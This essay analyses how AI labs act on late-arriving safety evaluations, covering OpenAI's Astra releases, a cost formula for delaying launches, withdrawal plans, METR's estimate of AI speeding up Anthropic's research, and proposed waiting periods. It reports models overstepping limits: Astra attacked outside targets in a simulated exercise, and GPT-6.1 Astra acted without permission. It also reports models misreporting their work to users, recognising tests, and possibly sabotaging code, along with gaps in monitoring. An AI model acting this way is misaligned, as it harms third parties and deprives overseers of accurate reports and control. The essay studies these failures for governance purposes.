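| September 3 | OpenAI released Astra broadly, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited to selected users | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent |
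| September 28 | The institute published its results on simulated attacks | Unknown |

OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gives a rare indication of how quickly a lab can act on an evaluation result. OpenAI wrote that it had run the latest evaluations "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion the night before. It therefore seems to have taken a few days to act on the scores and less than a day to announce its conclusion, though a routine result would probably take longer.

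A provisional Critical classification is burdensome because it restricts development as well as deployment, but it gave OpenAI 25 days to find better evidence before announcing a final rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

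OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used web browser without suggesting how to do it. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. If OpenAI had stopped at the first success, its case for the Critical rating would have been much weaker.

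The evidence was still mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway. It had already spent weeks preparing safeguards for a Critical model, so rating the model too high would have done fairly little extra harm by then.

OpenAI waited for the main cyber results but not for every test of how Astra behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra while it worked as an agent. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way. Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo's three days of testing weren't long enough to work around this.

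AISI also gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The aim was to test whether Astra would attack outside targets, for example by slipping malicious code into open-source software. According to the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

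AISI published its own post on September 28. OpenAI had known about the problem for at least 25 days by then, because its September 3 system card included the 60 runs, and its change log lists no later addition to that section. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in AISI's new results, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It's not clear why 29.2% is higher than the earlier 12%, or when OpenAI first saw the new figure. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when Astra came out, so some of the new results may date from after the release.

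Astra did worse than its predecessor, Sol, on AISI's test, and that comparison matters more than the exact percentage. On September 1, OpenAI had described Astra as far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own test, Sol had tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The system card included AISI's results for Astra but not for Sol, so readers could not compare the two models on AISI's test.

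AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so the 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of how it would behave for customers. Nothing public indicates that the September 28 results changed the release. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

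OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On the day AISI published its post, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. This time, the results had arrived before the scheduled launch and were bad.

The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily.

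OpenAI cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. This is good evidence that an internal test result can stop a launch at OpenAI even when the timing is awkward. It doesn't show that OpenAI would withdraw a model from paying customers over a similar result, because the company hadn't promised anyone outside it access to a finished product.

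Outside scientists welcomed the decision. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli pointed out that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez argued that such decisions shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. A lab in this position should include tests its engineers have never seen when it checks the next version.

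### When waiting is worth the cost

A lab can compare the cost of waiting with the harm it expects from releasing too early. Suppose that waiting w days for a result costs c dollars a day, and that there is a probability p that the result would forbid release. If the lab releases the model anyway and the result is bad, the model does h dollars of harm a day until the lab withdraws it. It also does harm I that withdrawal can't undo, such as teaching someone a dangerous method. The lab should wait if:

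p(hw + I) > cw

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose p is 5%, a bad model does $20 million of harm a day, and waiting costs $5 million a day. A ten-day wait then costs $50 million.

- If I is $200 million, the expected harm from releasing is 0.05 × ($200 million + $200 million) = $20 million, so the lab should release.
- If I is $2 billion, the expected harm is 0.05 × ($200 million + $2 billion) = $110 million, so the lab should wait.

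The length of the wait matters too. With I at $200 million, a two-day wait is worth it because it costs $10 million and the expected harm is $12 million, but a ten-day wait isn't. With I at $2 billion, the lab should be willing to wait for almost 25 days. This assumes that the irreversible harm would happen soon after release. If the harm would build up gradually, most of it belongs in h.

The hardest number to estimate is p. In the ten-day example, the lab should wait if p is above 12.5% in the first case and 2.3% in the second, but there are too few past launches to estimate p that precisely. If a lab had made ten releases with a result missing and none of the late results had been bad, the true rate of bad results could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 130 such releases without a bad result to show that the rate was below 2.3%.

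Evidence about the model itself is more useful. In the decision report for the June 30 launch, the model's likely hacking score was about 44%, just below the lab's 45% threshold for acting, and an outside evaluator's results were due on July 3. Waiting for them would have cost $15 million at the same daily rate. Even if I were only $200 million, waiting would have been worthwhile if p were above 5.8%. After a tester repaired a broken tool, the model had taken over the mock network in three of ten attempts, so p was probably well above 5.8%, and the lab should have waited.

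People inside a lab also have reasons to skew the estimates, because the company loses revenue by waiting and most of the harm from releasing too early would fall on outsiders. Testers would help prevent this by writing down their estimate of p before the product team tells them how much revenue a delay would lose. Waiting can also hurt the public. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them, so c should include what defenders lose during the delay. Some harms are too large to put a sensible value on. A lab might reasonably refuse to release a model that could help cause a pandemic until the result arrives, even if p is very small.

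The same calculation can compare all five options. The table below uses the figures from the ten-day example and adds invented ones for how much harm each option leaves and how much of the launch's value it gives up during the ten days.

| Option | Harm left | Value lost | Expected cost if I is $200 million | Expected cost if I is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 100% | $50 million | $50 million |
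| Release to a few customers | 10% | 70% | $37 million | $46 million |
| Release with the ability reduced | 30% | 30% | $21 million | $48 million |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 20% | 20% | $14 million | $32 million |
| Release as planned, withdraw if needed | 100% | 0% | $20 million | $110 million |

Stronger safeguards are the best option in both columns, which helps explain why provisional classification is popular. But when I is $2 billion, they have to remove about two-thirds of the harm to be better than a limited release. A lab can't assume that newly finished safeguards are this effective, so it should always have the results of the safeguard tests before it decides.

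### Making a late result count

A late result can change the decision only if the lab is able and willing to withdraw the model. By then, customers may have built products on it, and executives may demand stronger evidence for a withdrawal than they would have needed for a delay. The lab should therefore agree on the terms before release. If the executives in the example had insisted on launching on June 30, they could have signed something like this:

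| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A score above 45% on the evaluator's long hacking tasks |
| Response | Turn off code execution within four hours and withdraw the model within 24 |
| Owner | The risk officer, with a named deputy for the July 4 holiday |
| If no result arrives | On July 10, access shrinks to a small group of vetted customers |
| Replacement | The previous model, which stays available until the end of July |
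| After withdrawal | Search the records since June 30 for signs of misuse |

The trigger should be a number or an event that two people would interpret the same way. A phrase like "serious concerns" would start an argument when the lab needs to act quickly. The person responsible for acting on the trigger should be able to do so without calling a meeting. The lab also needs a deadline for missing results, because otherwise the model would stay on sale indefinitely if a test never finished.

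If a bad result arrives after deployment, a lab can sometimes restrict the model instead of removing it. OpenAI trained Astra with an optional stricter setting that refuses most cybersecurity requests with both defensive and offensive uses, and it applies a more conservative setting to accounts it considers risky. A lab could switch every customer to a setting like this within hours of the result, then decide what to do next.

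Before launch, staff need to test and time the withdrawal across every route people use to reach the model. OpenAI's system for catching Astra's misbehaviour doesn't cover one of its older interfaces for developers, and in some other cases it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work. A shutdown could have similar gaps. Six days after OpenAI thought it had shut down all the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, it found a version of them still in use.

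In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o three days after release because the new version flattered users too much. The rollback took about a day and returned users to the earlier version. No frontier lab seems to have publicly withdrawn a widely used model because a dangerous capability result arrived late, so it's hard to know how well plans to do so would work under pressure.

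### When a lab can't take the model back

A lab can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own computers, and people with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing, so the lab can't rely on blocking requests or strengthening safeguards either. If the lab gives the weights to only a few customers, the release stays limited only until one of them leaks the file.

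In the formula, harm no longer stops after w days. If it continued for a year at $20 million a day, with I at $200 million, the expected harm in the example would rise from $20 million to $375 million. Waiting ten days would be worthwhile if p were above 0.7%. Sam Altman made a similar argument in July 2025, when he delayed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests because the company couldn't withdraw the weights after release.

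Supporters of open weights can reply that an equally capable model may already be available for download, in which case a new one adds little harm. That is a good reason to use lower values of h and I, but the lab needs test results to know whether its model is no more dangerous than the existing one. The tests should include a version that the lab has retrained for misuse, since someone else will probably retrain the model that way.

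A lab that wants to publish its model's weights can still release in stages by first offering the model through its own servers. While the last tests finish, it can watch how people try to misuse the model and withdraw it if necessary. It should publish the weights only after it has every required result.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the lab doesn't choose when it happens. The ASL-3 rules for Claude Opus 4 therefore covered the security of the weights as well as what users could ask, and OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints. A lab that plans to rely on withdrawing a model needs to protect the weights from the day the model exists, because a stolen copy will keep working after the lab shuts down its own.

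## Internal use before testing is finished

A lab's own staff can use a model before it is released to customers. METR's November report on the speed of research at Anthropic drew on three recent models that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that the oldest of them, codenamed Model 2, finished training in July, at least 97 days before METR published its report on November 5. If Anthropic had tested Model 2 only when preparing to release it publicly, staff could have used it for more than three months without evaluation results.

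Shutting a model down also doesn't undo the work it has done. Staff use models to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of the next model. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. In the invented testing log from earlier, staff used a model for 17 days before its results reached leaders. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, they would have merged as much code as 136 days produced at the earlier rate. If the late result showed that the model hid faults in its code, someone would have to search all of that code.

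### Testing before staff get access

Problems can appear at this stage, as one did with the long-horizon model that OpenAI described in July. The model works on a single task for long stretches without help. By the time OpenAI restored staff access after the pause described earlier, the model had posted benchmark results publicly, so even limited internal use had effects outside the company.

In its July index, the Future of Life Institute called on labs to assess internal use before it begins. Such an assessment would catch dangers the lab already knows how to test for. It probably wouldn't have caught the failures in OpenAI's case, because the company's evaluations had missed them and they appeared only when staff used the model.

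A lab therefore needs tests before staff get access and close monitoring afterwards. It could require the quick automated tests before anyone but the testers uses a model, which should delay access by a few days. A small group could then work with the model on copies of the lab's systems, without open internet access. The lab would give all staff access only after the slower results had arrived, and would wait longer still before allowing the model to be used in research on the next one.

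OpenAI's November rules require a safety review before internal deployment. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

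Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but expects decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Anthropic and its outside reviewer spent most of 2026 disagreeing about measurements of the company's research speed, which supports his point.

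### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds applies if AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI research and development. Any such speedup would come from internal use, so a check at public release would not prevent it. Anthropic and METR discussed this issue repeatedly during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Risk Report | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research |
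| May 8 | METR's review of that report | Probably right, but on inadequate evidence |
| August | Anthropic's next Risk Report, public version | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than two times |
| September 22 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling caused by AI |
| Before November 5 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Models improving about 1.7 times as fast as before |
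| November 5 | METR's own assessment | About 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | About 1.88 times as fast, but AI has not doubled the pace |
| November 10 | Anthropic's updated filing for investors | Threshold met |

The figures of 1.7 and 1.9, like the earlier 1.88 estimate, measure acceleration from all causes, while the threshold concerns only the part caused by AI. A total of 1.9 could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's September statement.

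### The February and August reports

METR questioned the staff survey behind Anthropic's February argument, and in May it found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. This was a serious omission, because in November METR reported a large speed-up with humans still in charge.

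METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the February evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of such reports is reassuring only after customers have used a model for some time, so it can't help a lab decide whether its staff should start using one.

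METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also covered an older model, and it specifies that its claims don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an October statement by Amodei that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic therefore already had a stronger model when METR published its review in May.

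By August, the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report expressed different levels of certainty about the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

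Anthropic's leaders presumably had the private version and so knew in August how close the result was, while everyone else had to wait. In its November 5 review, METR could comment only on the models Anthropic had on July 15. Two more of the unreleased models finished training after that date, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

### Newer models or a different method

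According to thezvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with the later figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate then rose from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9 because, METR said, it had included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The choice of method can change the estimate much more. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are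 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that research at Anthropic sped up in between, because it is small compared with METR's interval. The unreleased models are still important evidence because they make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at its old rate. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

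The index has other weaknesses, which Infobae summarises. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, so they are less likely to have chosen a method because it gave a high number.

An average since October 2025 also can't show the current pace. If Anthropic's models had improved at 1.5 times the old rate for eight months and at 2.7 times for the next four, the average over the year would still be 1.9. A lab that wants to know how its newest model affects its research speed needs a faster measure, such as the time its teams take to finish a standard set of experiments.

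### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

If the total is S times the old rate and AI accounts for a share a of the increase, then:

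pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + a(S − 1)

If the total pace (S) is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (a), AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old rate, which is less than double. At the ends of METR's interval, that figure would be 1.4 or 2.44. With the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to double the pace.

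The result also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI before October 2025. If that help had made research 20% faster, AI's total contribution compared with having no AI would be a factor of 1.72 × 1.2, or about 2.06. Whether the threshold is crossed might therefore depend on an assumption about 2024 that is unrelated to the newest model.

Staff estimates are much higher. Employees' estimate of about 12 times for their own productivity came from informal Slack polls, and The Indian Express reports that it was double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees had answered quickly, and a productive employee doesn't speed up everything the company does. Suppose half of a research project's time is staff work and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the staff work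 12 times faster but didn't shorten the waiting, the whole project would go only about 1.85 times faster.

Kwa also estimated individual output, using the volume of code. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces, provided the extra code is as good and concise as the old code. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, Anthropic's models could be improving at less than twice the old rate, for the same reason as in the 12-fold example.

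### What the redactions hide

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about 15 people. They could see benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders can follow the argument based on the capabilities index but have to trust METR on most of the rest.

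This affects the 80% estimate in particular, because checking it requires knowing how much progress came from better training methods, extra staff and other causes, and how much of that work AI had done. thezvi reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Without the analysis, readers can't tell which new facts led to those changes.

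The redactions also hide disagreements. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team was divided on some points and that the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information from METR itself.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details would help other developers go faster. This is a good reason to hide training methods but a weaker one to be vague about whether the company has crossed its own threshold, because knowing that wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

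### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't carry out the assessment, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, METR said only that it was plausible that the July 15 models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

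McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in reply to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

In its investor filing on November 10, Anthropic reversed its position and agreed with Cotra, but it relied partly on acceleration it expected. The calculation above suggests that the evidence up to October didn't settle whether AI had already doubled the pace, so including expected acceleration mattered.

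The case also shows that a lab may be slow to recognise this kind of change. In August, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. Staff kept using the models between those months. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part in research.

### Anthropic's 14 days

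On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a waiting period, which gives testers a fixed time with a model before the lab may put it to a stated use. According to the terms quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. Tech Trenches adds that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The terms apparently allow staff to use the model for other things during those 14 days, such as writing code for products.

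Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

These measures came after METR's report, but the report may not have caused them. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a filing on October 26, ten days before METR published its report, and had said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft.

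### Longer waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this period considerably. Safety work would be exempt. Lifland describes the period as running from a model's development to its use in AI research, so the law would need to define the exact starting day.

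The AI Futures Project has proposed a nine-month wait. Anna Wang has instead proposed a minimum testing period, with checkpoints registered with an auditor. The auditor would have a dated record of each version, so a lab couldn't later claim that the period had started earlier than it did. Her proposal also ties the wait to testing, because a lab could let a fixed period pass without doing any.

The table below shows how far the strongest model a lab is allowed to use for research would lag behind its newest model if ability doubles every 120 days. It also shows what kind of testing could be done in the time available.

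| Waiting period | Newest model compared with the one in use | Testing that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times as capable | Quick tests and a typical METR evaluation, if nothing breaks |
| 60 days | 1.41 | A 20-business-day outside evaluation, with analysis and review |
| 90 days | 1.68 | The same, with time to repeat tests that failed |
| Nine months | 4.9 | A trial with novices, including recruitment and analysis |

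Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much these rules would slow progress toward fully automating AI research and toward automating nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

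These are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer period Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. He thinks this is slightly too low.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level of ability, and six such waits would total only 84 days. He is clearly right if the purpose is to give society time to prepare. But the wait could still help if the purpose is to get a test result before the model starts work on its successor. Lifland also sees some value in practising the method.

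### Competitors who don't wait

If only one lab waits, it may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. In the October statement that Tech Trenches cites, Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

This objection is weak if the delay is 14 days, because the lab would be doing its research with a model about 8% less capable than its newest one. That gap is probably smaller than the difference between two companies' best models in a typical month. A 90-day delay would be a serious handicap that few companies would accept voluntarily. Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, and he wants compliance to be compulsory.

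He also argues that good practices spread, because companies become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. Recruitment may persuade a competitor to copy an easy practice such as a two-week wait, but it seems much less likely to persuade one to wait three months.

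A national law would still not bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Labs could wait the shorter time needed for testing without such an agreement. If a lab's newest model sabotages code, the lab gains something by learning this before the model helps write the next one, even in a close race.

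### Fewer checkpoints submitted

If every registered checkpoint requires an auditor and a waiting period, a lab may register as few as it can to avoid the work and scrutiny that come with each one. The wait itself gives the lab little reason to register fewer, because waiting periods can overlap. A lab that registers a new version every month and waits 60 days for each will still clear one every month, two months late.

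An auditor can remove most of this incentive by blocking staff from using any version for capability research until the lab has registered it and the period has ended. A lab that registers only one version in six months would then have to do its capability research with an old model. It could still test other versions, but not use them for that research.

The definition of a new model leaves a larger gap. Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law covers significantly more capable ones. A lab could make several improvements, judge each too small to count, and never have to wait. Risk reports that describe only the latest changes have the same problem. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last version that completed a waiting period, not with the one just before it.

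The end of training can be unclear because labs often continue reinforcement learning for weeks and save usable checkpoints throughout. A testing deadline counted from the end of training doesn't cover checkpoints that staff use while training continues. It would be simpler to set a new deadline whenever a lab saves a version it wants to use for research.

### The exemption for safety work

Without an exemption, a waiting period would keep the best model away from the people trying to make it safe. They may need it to find security flaws or build better monitors, and testers have to run it.

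But much safety work also makes models more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for research. A tool that searches a model's training records for signs of misbehaviour could help another team find better training data. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work, and that outsiders can't check.

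A lab could make the exemption easier to check by letting safety staff use the new model from the first day but keeping anything it produced out of other models' training until the period ended. The lab would also record the purpose of each project before it started. Embedded evaluators could then compare the recorded purposes of a sample of projects with the code and data they produced, which is easier than judging what a researcher intended.

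This would delay some useful safety work. For example, if the model found a better way to train its successor to be honest, the lab would have to wait 14 days to use it. That delay seems minor, since training a successor takes much longer than two weeks.

### Time that passes without useful tests

A fixed wait can end before leaders have the result. In the invented testing log, a 14-day wait would have ended on March 15, but leaders didn't receive the results until March 22. The lab would have kept its promise and still started using the model for research before leaders knew what the test had found.

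The 14-day commitment, as Häggström quotes it, doesn't require Anthropic to finish any test during the period. A wait without tests would still slow the research down a little, but the company would learn nothing about the model from it. A lab that has every result it needs after 20 days would gain little safety information from waiting another 70, although someone who wants to slow AI progress would still want it to wait.

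Since those two aims call for different rules, a lab should write down which one it is pursuing. If the aim is testing, the period should end on a fixed date or when all the required results have reached the people who decide, whichever is later. Under this rule, capability research with the new model in the example could have started on March 25, the day leaders made their decision. If a test broke and the results came in April, the research could not start until then, and the research team would have a good reason to help fix the test.
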